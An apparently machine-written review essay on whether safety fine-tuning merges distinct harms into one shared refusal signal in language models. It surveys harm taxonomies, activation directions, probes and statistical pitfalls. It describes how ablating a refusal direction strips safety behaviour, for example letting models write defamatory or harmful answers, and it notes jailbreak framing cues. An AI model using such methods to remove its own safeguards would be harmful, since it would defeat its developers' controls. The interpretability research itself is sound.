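# Does safety fine-tuning merge different harms into one category of things to avoid?

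## Safety training, harm categories and how researchers read a model's activations

Safety fine-tuning trains a chat model to decline or redirect many kinds of harmful requests. A model with this training will usually decline to write a joke built on a racial slur, explain how to build a bomb, give out a stranger's home address, or provide a laboratory protocol that makes a virus spread more easily. The objections to these requests have little in common. The joke demeans people for their ancestry. The bomb could kill anyone near it. The address is an ordinary fact, but a stalker could use it to find the person. The protocol request is dual-use because the answer might help a vaccine laboratory as much as an attacker.

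A person who refused all four requests could say what was wrong with each. It is less clear what happens inside a model. Training might leave it with separate concepts of hatred, violence, privacy and disease, each of which can lead to a refusal, or it might merge the harms into one general signal that means roughly "avoid this". In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) study a version of this question by asking whether the weights that produce harmful text encode a single idea of harmfulness or a set of unrelated abilities. A shared signal could protect against harms that training didn't cover, but it could also make a model worse at telling a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it.

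### How a model learns to decline

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages that strengthen skills such as mathematics and the handling of long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text in the style in which it began and has little tendency to refuse requests.

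Further training turns the base model into a tuned model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to reproduce the answers. In preference tuning, they use two answers to the same prompt and make the model more likely to produce the better one. Some developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Others train the chat model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. The Olmo 3 team used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for results such as writing code that passed a test.

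The base training stages of the largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days. The later stages took about nine, and safety was only one of their several aims. So most of what a tuned model represents about bombs or slurs presumably predates its safety training, and the later stages mainly teach it how to respond.

Models are often trained to respond to very different harms in the same way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how a team at OpenAI trained refusals using a simplified example of a written policy, rather than the company's real one. Requests for hateful content, illegal sexual content and help with crime all called for a "hard refusal", containing only a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot comply. The exception was self-harm, which called for a "soft refusal" that acknowledges the person's emotional state before declining.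 The training prompts included about five times as many hard refusals as soft ones. A second model graded each answer against rules of this kind, and its grades formed part of the reward. The chat model was therefore trained to give nearly the same reply to a request for malware as to a request for racist abuse.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, describes the older approach as a binary decision in which the model complies fully with safe prompts and responds to unsafe ones with a stock apology.

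Merging is a natural worry because a network that should give the same output for many inputs can do so without keeping the inputs apart. A single internal signal that triggers a stock reply would be a simple solution, but it isn't inevitable. The model still needs to distinguish a bomb from a slur to answer a history question about either. Safety data also carry some information about which harm is at stake. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that most answers in one collection of safety examples combined a boilerplate refusal, which could follow any harmful prompt, with a rationale. The rationale usually names the problem, so an answer about forged banknotes mentions that counterfeiting is illegal.

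Stock refusals are also more typical of older models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories and sorted the refusals by the reason given. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and Llama-3.1-8B gave none in 77%. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, gave an ethical reason in 92%. Overall, refusals also varied with the type of harm. Requests about suicide and self-harm drew the most sympathy, and requests about sexual and violent crimes drew the fewest constructive alternatives.

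Some developers have changed the training target. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues gave each safety category its own specification and multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so that a partial answer could earn a high reward if it stayed within the rules.

Researchers outside AI companies can examine the activations only of models whose weights are public, and Llama 3 models appear throughout this literature. Much of the evidence about merging therefore comes from older models with fairly uniform refusals, where we would most expect to find merging.

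### Lists of harms

To test whether a model distinguishes between harms, researchers need a list of harms. Several relevant studies use CatQA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, a paper on restoring lost safety training. CatQA has 11 categories of harm, each with five subcategories of ten questions, for 550 questions in all.

| CatQA category | Subcategories |
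|---|---|
| Illegal activity | drugs; weapons; cybercrime; robbery and theft; human trafficking |
| Child abuse | sexual exploitation; physical abuse; emotional abuse; neglect; online predation |
| Hate, harassment and violence | racial hate; violence based on gender; intolerance of religions; online bullying; terrorism |
| Malware and viruses | spyware; adware; ransomware; trojans; malicious software in general |
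| Physical harm | making weapons; assault; self-harm; handling dangerous materials; unsafe practices |
| Economic harm | employment scams; investment scams; manipulation of markets; financial fraud; theft of intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | scamming; counterfeiting; phishing; stolen identities; false advertising |
| Adult content | pornography; erotic text; nude imagery; explicit dialogue; adult humour |
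| Political campaigning | election advertising; misinformation; lobbying; activism; partisan commentary |
| Privacy violation | data theft; surveillance; doxxing; deepfakes; location tracking |
| Tailored financial advice | investments; retirement; tax; real estate; debt |

The last row looks out of place next to child abuse because Bhardwaj and colleagues took their categories from a list of uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had used the same 11 categories and traced each to the companies' terms. OpenAI's terms ruled out tailored financial advice "without qualified review", and Meta's ruled out the unlicensed practice of professions. These rules restrict who may give advice, and they are on the list because a company prohibited the use, regardless of its moral weight.

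Other boundaries between categories are just as much a matter of convention. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm. Employment scams count as economic harm, while scamming in general counts as fraud.

BeaverTails, from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), is far larger and divides harms differently. It has 14 categories, including animal abuse, privacy violation, self-harm and a broad class for controversial topics and politics. Crowdworkers made 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs. They judged each question together with its answer, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counts as safe. A pair can have several labels. The discrimination and hate speech labels have a correlation of 0.41, and violence correlates noticeably with "non-violent unethical behavior" because the violence category includes incitement and practical help with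 crime. The workers agreed only about 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe or unsafe.

Overlap inside a model is therefore limited evidence that safety training merged two categories. If the categories share examples, any internal signal computed from those examples will overlap whether or not training merged anything. Conversely, a category such as financial advice may look separate from the rest simply because it contains little harm.

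### Activations and directions

While a model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token at every layer. In Llama-3-8B, each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Most of the studies read activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. For example, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, record the activation at the last token of the user's instruction, when the model has processed the whole request but not begun to reply.

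An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. If a direction represents harm, the activation for a bomb request should lie further along it than the activation for a cake recipe request.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite ways. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked directions for six moral concepts in a small Olmo model during pretraining. Their average cosine similarity was 0.06 before training and 0.29 at the end of the period studied. A model's activation space has so many dimensions that two random directions are almost always close to orthogonal, so 0.29 indicates that the six concepts have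 something in common, though they are far from identical.

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages each set and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(p)$$

Here $x(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$ at a chosen layer and token, and $|D|$ is the number of prompts in a set. Whatever the two sets share tends to cancel, leaving the differences between them, so the meaning of the direction depends on the choice of harmless prompts. If bomb requests are compared with cake recipes, $v$ will contain the topic of explosives as well as harm. Park and colleagues guarded against this with matched pairs, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal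 cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This gives a clean contrast, but harm and refusal then always occur together in the data, so the resulting direction may contain some of each.

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed description. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of the many thousands of features it has learned. People can often work out what a feature responds to from the text that activates it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* to find features that were active more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered. The method can show that two refusals share some features and differ in others. But the rewritten activation only approximates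 the original, the names of the features are human interpretations, and someone has to train an autoencoder for each model. Joad and colleagues found no public one for the Qwen model in their study, so they left that model out of this analysis.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a text is harmful, from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) scores harmfulness probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the best single-layer probe scored 0.70 on BeaverTails and 0.96 on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. The model is the same in both cases, so a low score may reflect disputed labels as much as information missing from the activations.

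Researchers can also use probes to compare stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that a probe for truth made fewer errors on the tuned versions of Olmo 3 than on the base model, regardless of how many labelled examples it was trained on. Tuning had made the information easier to read. A probe cannot show whether the model uses this information, because a network can carry information that never affects its output.

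To test how a direction affects a model's behavior, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a direction $r$ to each activation $x$, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered a Gemma model with a refusal direction, whose strength governs whether the model declines a request. The model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction, so that $x$ becomes $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$ when $r$ has length one. With its refusal direction ablated, a Llama 3 model wrote a defamatory article that it otherwise refused to write.

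If behaviour changes in this way, the direction influences it. How much it does so in ordinary use is harder to say, because a strong enough push can put a model into states that no real prompt would produce. Researchers also choose how strongly to steer. Park and colleagues steered two of their models at 0.25 on a common scale but had to use 0.6 on the third to see much effect, so the effect sizes cannot be compared across models. Steering with random directions is a useful control because it shows how much change comes from the disturbance alone.

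Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from a successful intervention. Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Joad and colleagues, using the same two operations, say only that they test whether a direction is relevant. Orgad and colleagues intervene on weights instead of activations. They set to zero a tiny fraction of the weights that supports harmful answers, and claim only that these weights are necessary for such answers. When they zeroed all the other weights instead, the model stopped working.

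## Four things "collapse" could mean, and how to test each

A claim that safety fine-tuning "collapses" different harms could mean any of four things:

- Information loss: the tuned model no longer encodes which harm a request involves.
- A larger shared part: the harms stay distinct inside the model, but training enlarges the component they have in common.
- A shared output: distinct signals for different harms all feed one refusal response.
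- Loss of discrimination in conduct: the model treats unlike cases alike, for instance by refusing a harmless question because it mentions a bomb.

Evidence for one of these meanings is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a single direction controls refusal for every harm, that is evidence of a shared output. It doesn't follow that the model has no separate concepts of hatred and fraud, because that is a claim about information. A toy example shows why the first doesn't imply the second.

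### An imagined model

Imagine a model whose activations contain only three numbers. The first is a general warning, the second registers signs of physical injury and the third registers signs of intrusion into someone's private life. In the base model, four requests produce these activations:

| Request | Warning | Injury | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Find a stranger's home address | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
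| Explain how bomb disposal teams work | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Explain how post offices sort addresses | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Subtracting each harmless activation from its harmful counterpart gives a harm direction of (1, 2, 0) for bombs and (1, 0, 2) for addresses. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 1/5, or 0.2. The base model answers all four requests. Suppose developers then train it in four different ways.

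| Result of training | Bomb request | Address request | Cosine of the two harm directions | When the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information loss | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | warning above 0.5; one stock reply |
| Larger shared part | (4, 2.5, 0) | (4, 0, 2.5) | 0.8 | injury above 1 or intrusion above 1; a separate reply for each |
| Shared output | (1, 2.5, 0) | (1, 0, 2.5) | 0.2 | injury plus intrusion above 1; one stock reply |
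| Loss of discrimination | (1, 2.5, 0) | (1, 0, 2.5) | 0.2 | injury above 0.3 or intrusion above 0.3; a separate reply for each |

In the information-loss version, training has erased the second and third numbers for every request, so nothing distinguishes requests about bombs from requests about addresses. The model still refuses both harmful requests and answers both harmless ones. If its developers want the same apology for every harm, it behaves as they intend. The general warning is no larger than before. This version also lacks a shared output in the sense above, because no distinct signals remain to feed the refusal.

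The general warning, which both harms share, has quadrupled, so the two harm directions are close to parallel. But the second and third numbers still separate bombs from addresses exactly as well as they did before training. The refusals don't depend on the general warning, because injury and intrusion each trigger their own reply.

The shared-output version has the same activations as the base model. It adds only a rule that sums the injury and intrusion scores and issues a stock apology when the total passes 1. The harmless questions score 0.5, so the model answers them. The loss-of-discrimination version also leaves the activations unchanged, but it has separate triggers for injury and intrusion. Both are far too sensitive, so the model refuses to explain bomb disposal or how post is sorted.

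The model with information loss and the model with a shared output give the same replies to all four requests, so nobody could distinguish them by reading a transcript. Under information loss, the cosine rose to 1 because the parts specific to each harm shrank, even though the shared part didn't grow. A study therefore needs to report lengths as well as angles to show whether the shared part grew or everything else shrank.

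Real training could produce several of these effects at once, and one might cause another. For example, a strong general warning could make harmless lookalikes harder to answer. But a causal link like this would need its own evidence.

### Evidence for and against each claim

Literal information loss almost never happens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token of a standard language model, and that ordinary training preserves this property. The paper also reports billions of tests on six models, which found no two prompts with the same activation. So a bomb request and an address request will almost surely produce different activations in a tuned model. The claim that tuning loses information is only interesting if it means information that later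 layers could readily use, which researchers usually approximate by what a simple probe can read.

The natural test is to train one probe on the base model and another on the tuned model to classify prompts by category of harm, using the same prompts and layers for both. If the first probe works but the second does no better than chance, it is plausible that tuning removed the information. If both work equally well, the claim that tuning removed it is wrong for those categories. The base model matters because pretraining may never have separated, say, financial fraud from counterfeiting, in which case a probe would fail on the tuned model even if tuning had removed nothing.

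A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since the information may survive in a form the probe cannot detect. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of the 55 subcategories of CatQA to separate its harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then removed the direction each probe had used and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were also highly accurate, so removing a single direction had not removed the information.

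*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) offers a stricter standard. It gives four conditions for saying that a subspace (the space spanned by a set of directions) encodes a concept. Removing the subspace should remove all information about the concept (erasure) and leave other information intact (stability). Keeping only the subspace should preserve all information about the concept (encapsulation) and nothing else (containment). In its tests on grammar, one direction was enough to control whether two models wrote singular or plural verbs, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French. If the base model had a subspace for privacy harm that met these conditions and the tuned model had no counterpart, that would be much better evidence of information loss than a drop in one probe's accuracy.

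Testing for a larger shared part also requires measuring the base model, because the claim is that the shared part grew during safety training. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measured the directions for six moral concepts, such as care and loyalty, in models that had received no safety training. The average cosine between them was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. A researcher who found 0.26 in a tuned model, without measuring the base model, might have attributed the overlap to safety training when it came from pretraining.

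The comparison has to use the same method on the base and tuned models. On the same moral sentences, the average cosine was 0.41 when Reblitz-Richardson computed directions as differences in means and 0.22 when the directions came from probe weights. A difference that large between a base and a tuned model would look like an important effect of fine-tuning, even if it came only from the change in method.

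It also isn't obvious how high a cosine should count as "the same direction", because limited data make every estimate noisy. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, handles this well by building each direction twice, from two separate groups of speakers, and comparing the results. The two estimates of anger had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. Anger and surprise were therefore almost as similar as the data could show, though a reader who saw only the 0.60 would probably have called them related but distinct. For harms, this would mean building a fraud direction from each half of the fraud prompts, and checking whether the two are any more similar to each other than to the malware direction.

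Some studies support a claim of sharing by counting how many dimensions a set of harm directions occupies, or by reporting how much of their variance lies along one leading axis. This adds little. For $k$ directions of equal length that are all about equally similar, with average cosine $\bar{c}$, the leading axis captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{c}}{k}$$

which is just the average cosine in another form. Reblitz-Richardson checked this formula on three sets of concepts, and it was correct to within 0.01 each time.

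The shared-output claim concerns how the tuned model works now, so testing it requires an intervention on that model but no base model. The claim has strong support if ablating one direction stops the model from refusing hate speech, malware and privacy violations alike, while a probe can still distinguish the harms. If the ablation stopped only the malware refusals, that would count against the claim, because it would suggest that each harm triggers refusal through its own mechanism.

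Only a model's behaviour can show whether it has stopped distinguishing between cases in how it responds. To test this, researchers can give the model cases that call for different responses and check whether it responds appropriately to each. These might be a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it, or two messages about different harms, such as one from a person describing thoughts of suicide and one from a person asking for ransomware. The responses have to be judged against a written policy or by people, who may disagree about borderline cases. A base model is a poor standard because it may answer everything.

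### How a common baseline makes unrelated harms look alike

Tests for a larger shared part depend on harm directions, and a very common way of computing these directions makes them similar by construction. Many studies use one set of harmless prompts, often everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and subtract its average from the average of each harm category, so every direction contains the same subtracted average.

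Let $m$ be the overall mean of the activations. Suppose that the average for harm category $i$ lies at distance $a$ from it, in the direction of a unit vector $u_i$, and the harmless average lies at distance $b$, in the direction of a unit vector $h$. The direction for category $i$ is then

$$v_i = (m + a\,u_i) - (m + b\,h) = a\,u_i - b\,h$$

Now suppose that the harms have nothing to do with each other or with the harmless prompts. The unit vectors are then almost orthogonal, so the products $u_i \cdot u_j$, $u_i \cdot h$ and $u_j \cdot h$ are all close to zero. Only the baseline term survives when we multiply two directions together:

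$$v_i \cdot v_j \approx b^2, \qquad \|v_i\|^2 \approx a^2 + b^2, \qquad \cos(v_i, v_j) \approx \frac{b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If the harm categories and the harmless prompts are equally far from the overall mean, then $a = b$ and the expected cosine is 0.5. This similarity comes from the difference between the prompts in all the harm categories and one particular set of everyday instructions, but a researcher who expected 0 for unrelated harms would mistake it for a substantial shared concept of harm. If the harmless average is three times as far from the overall mean as the harm categories are, the cosine rises to 0.9.

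This is an illustration, not a correction to subtract from published results, because real categories are not independent and their averages don't sit at equal distances. The same arithmetic applies in medical trials. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* describes a trial that compared a heart drug and an implanted defibrillator with a single placebo group. If the placebo patients happen to do badly, both treatments look good. With groups of equal size, the expected correlation between the two results is 0.5. Trial designers can reduce this correlation by recruiting more placebo patients, because it comes from chance variation in the placebo group. A larger set of Alpaca prompts wouldn't help in the same way, because it would only estimate the same unsuitable baseline more precisely.

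Measurements on real models are close to the illustration. Reblitz-Richardson compared six unrelated concepts, including tense, grammaticality and topic, with one pool of 40 neutral statements. The resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.53, twice that of the six moral concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) reports even higher averages, roughly 0.7 to 0.8, for the directions of 136 mathematical concepts. Each concept was compared with a single baseline, either general mathematics or texts on subjects like cooking and law. Texts about one concept scored nearly as high on an unrelated concept as on a closely related one.

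This problem could affect the study by Shah and colleagues. They trained all 55 harm probes against the same ten Alpaca prompts and found that, at almost every layer, a single axis captured at least 95% of the variation among the resulting directions. By the formula for the leading axis, that implies an average cosine of about 0.95. Unrelated harms could produce the same number if the harmless average were a little over four times as far from the mean as the harm averages. That is a large gap, and some of the similarity may well be real, but the study's design can't show how much.

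The remedy is to give each harm its own harmless prompts on the same topic and in the same form, as Park and colleagues did with their pairs about cannabis and tomatoes. The harmless average for category $i$ then has its own direction $h_i$, and the surviving term becomes $b^2\,(h_i \cdot h_j)$, which is close to zero when the topics are unrelated. When Reblitz-Richardson gave each non-moral concept its own matched sentences, their average cosine was 0.013, compared with 0.53 when they shared a common pool. The moral concepts also had matched sentences, so most of their 0.26 probably reflects something they really share, though part of it may be emotion, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones.

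Matching reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If every harmless prompt differs from its matched harmful prompt in some other consistent way, that difference becomes a new common baseline. Several of the harmless examples that Park and colleagues print are also wholesome, so a cheerful tone could be part of what their directions share.

Gangloff instead subtracts the average of all the concepts from each one. This brought the average cosine to zero and made it much easier to tell related concepts from unrelated ones. The method works well for testing whether fraud is closer to malware than to hate speech, but it can't be used to test whether harms share a common part, because subtracting the average removes that part.

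### Vocabulary, overlapping labels and refusals

Probes can also succeed without detecting harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, and they got more than 98% right on new examples from the same datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, usually got more than 95%. The probes did very badly on other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B that scored 99.4% on new examples from its original datasets recognised only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

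Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful prompts into innocent ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these as malicious. When the team rephrased the innocent prompts as well, accuracy mostly recovered, which suggests that the probes had relied heavily on how malicious prompts in these datasets are worded. The probes also reacted to particular words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. In a technical report on Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace got near-perfect scores from harm directions even on an untrained version of the model.

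The wording of prompts can mislead a test for merging in either direction. Harmful prompts in a dataset often share a phrasing that everyday instructions lack, which makes different harms look more alike than they are. But a probe that classifies harms can succeed by detecting words like "address" or "virus", which makes the tuned model appear to still distinguish privacy from malware when it has only retained the words. Guerner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb would reveal the grammatical number even after someone had removed every trace of number itself.

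Rewriting test prompts with new vocabulary helps, and so does repeating the analysis on word counts. Gangloff tried the second check and found that word statistics distinguished the mathematical concepts better than activations did at any layer of the four models. Word statistics also accounted for everything the directions had captured about how close two concepts are. If word counts reproduce a pattern among harms, the pattern is weak evidence about the model's concepts.

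Prompts shared between categories are another trap, and a simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the prompts in each of two equally large categories falls under both labels, and that the shared prompts and the two remainders would otherwise give orthogonal directions of equal length. The overlap alone then produces a cosine of

$$\frac{f^2}{f^2 + (1-f)^2}$$

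This is only about 0.06 when a fifth of the prompts are shared, but 0.5 when half are. The overlap among BeaverTails labels could therefore matter a lot for a pair such as discrimination and hate speech, but very little for animal abuse and misinformation about laws, whose labels Ji and colleagues found to be uncorrelated.

Switching to another dataset may not solve this, because each dataset divides harm differently. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counted at least ten labelling schemes that do not translate into one another. One Hausa dataset uses a single label for offensive text that covers both hate speech and harassment. *CourtGuard* (2026) traces some apparent errors by safety classifiers to BeaverTails categories, such as controversial topics, that other hazard lists define differently or leave out. A researcher can remove prompts with more than one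 label before computing directions, then check whether the result holds under a second taxonomy. A claim that privacy is separate from other harms is much more convincing if it holds after both steps.

The last mistake is to treat refusal as a measure of whether the model registers harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by including harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's activations for accepted harmful requests clustered with those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole input, after the formatting markers that follow the user's text, they clustered with those for other accepted requests, so activations there tracked the model's coming response instead of harm.

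Zhao and colleagues then steered models while asking them whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, where "Certainly" meant yes. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though that direction makes models refuse harmless requests in ordinary conversation. So a model can refuse a request without classifying it as harmful.

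Counting refusals and using prompt sets filtered by refusal, such as the pairs from Park and colleagues, both hide this difference. In the shared-output version of the imagined model, the rule that adds injury to intrusion gives requests about bombs and addresses the same score of 2.5 and the same apology. A study that measured only refusals would find one signal for both harms and miss the two separate numbers that are added to produce it.

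## Refusal as one control with many inputs

The best-known evidence for a shared output comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In every model, they found one direction that they call necessary and sufficient for refusal, because removing it greatly reduced refusals and adding it produced them.

Their harmful prompts came from four collections that mix many kinds of misuse, so each direction is an average over harms. It is informative that an average worked at all. Suppose a model bases its refusals on a direction $r$, and an activation has strength $s$ along it. If a researcher intervenes with some other direction, whose cosine similarity with $r$ is $c$, then the strength along $r$ becomes (ignoring everything else in the activation)

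$$\text{after ablation: } s\,(1-c^2) \qquad\qquad \text{after steering: } s+\alpha c$$

If ten harms each had their own refusal direction, all at right angles to one another, the average of the ten would have a cosine of about 0.32 with each. Ablating that average would leave 90% of every signal in place, and the model would presumably go on refusing. The real ablations reduced refusal far more than we would expect in that case, so these models are unlikely to have a separate, unrelated control for each harm.

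The direction may not be the only control. Arditi and colleagues chose it from many candidates, taken from different layers and tokens, because it had the strongest effect on refusal with the least effect on anything else. It also isn't always necessary, since something else can evidently keep Llama 2 from giving harmful answers. With the direction removed, the smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests in a HarmBench test, but only 23% when the developers' standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, came first. For the largest Llama 2, the figures were 63% and 4%. Qwen models showed no such gap.

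### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has several dimensions. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimisation to search for directions with the right effects: adding one should make the model refuse harmless prompts, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its other behaviour alone. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

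$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ directions $b_i$ at right angles to one another. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, though the effects became less reliable as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than small ones.

A single control could explain the steering results for these cones. Five orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the same direction $r$, so adding any of them would push the model towards refusal. But ablating one of the five would leave 80% of the signal along $r$, so the ablation results are harder to reconcile with a single direction.

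Orthogonal directions can still interact, because later layers may combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened an orthogonal one in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several directions per model approximately met this standard and still affected refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In a small Gemma model, ablating four or more of them together had a larger effect than ablating the usual difference-in-means direction.

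Both sets of findings could be true of a model in which several directions control a single decision to refuse. Like the shared-output model in the previous section, it would add up its signals and refuse when the total passes a threshold. Removing one signal may bring the total below the threshold, and adding enough of any one will push it above, so each signal looks both necessary and sufficient.

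The extra dimensions are evidence against merging only if they correspond to different harms, and nothing in the search would have made them do so. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target answers, generated with the ordinary refusal direction, and they name the shared targets as a limitation. Optimisation can also find directions that a model rarely uses. To check for this, the researchers tested one of the independent directions and found that specially constructed text could weaken it. This shows that the direction responds to input, but not how much it matters for ordinary requests.

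Another approach is to look at what safety training changes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, further trained an already tuned Llama 3.1 8B model to refuse jailbreaks (harmful requests written to get around a model's refusals). They fitted a linear map, $x \mapsto Wx + b$, from the activations before this training to those after it. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so they broke down $W - I$ into orthogonal directions and ranked them by size.

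The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. In the first ten layers, it accounted for nearly all of the change under supervised fine-tuning, and the number of important directions peaked around layer 20. Some smaller directions had recognisable meanings. One responded to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the name "ChatGPT" in a role-playing instruction. The fiction direction slightly weakened the later refusal signal, while the largest direction in the same layer contributed strongly to it.

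These dimensions describe how someone has disguised a request, and have little to do with whether it concerns hatred or fraud. The training began with a model that could already recognise harmful content, and Pan and colleagues point out that features the model already had need not appear in the change that training produced. Their evidence shows that refusal depends on several cues. Separate controls for different harms would be evidence against a shared output, but neither Pan and colleagues nor Wollschläger and colleagues looked for them.

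### Recognising harm and declining to answer

If different harms share refusal as an output, we would expect something more specific to feed into it. As the previous section described, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and the coming refusal at the end of the whole input. They measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two.

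In their reply-inversion task, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm. A model that recognises harm should answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, while "No" sounds like a refusal. A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", and one that represents refusal should push it towards "No".

For harmless requests, the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No". This is weak evidence by itself, because the answer was already "No" and the direction may have done nothing. Harmful requests give stronger evidence. When asked about a user who wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes this to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction. Taken literally, a stronger refusal signal makes the model deny that building a bomb could cause harm, which is the opposite of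 what we would expect if the signal represented harm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction directly triggers words that express refusal.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding for another kind of refusal. It examines a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates admitting ignorance from giving a wrong answer. The ten tokens this direction promotes most are all versions of "as", a common opening for the model's "don't know" replies. The paper treats this as distinct from safety refusal, but the finding shows that a refusal direction may represent only the choice of an opening phrase, with no information about why the model is declining.

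Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. We would expect this if different harms led to a shared refusal output, because the model's representations of those harms would differ more where it processes the request than where it prepares the reply.

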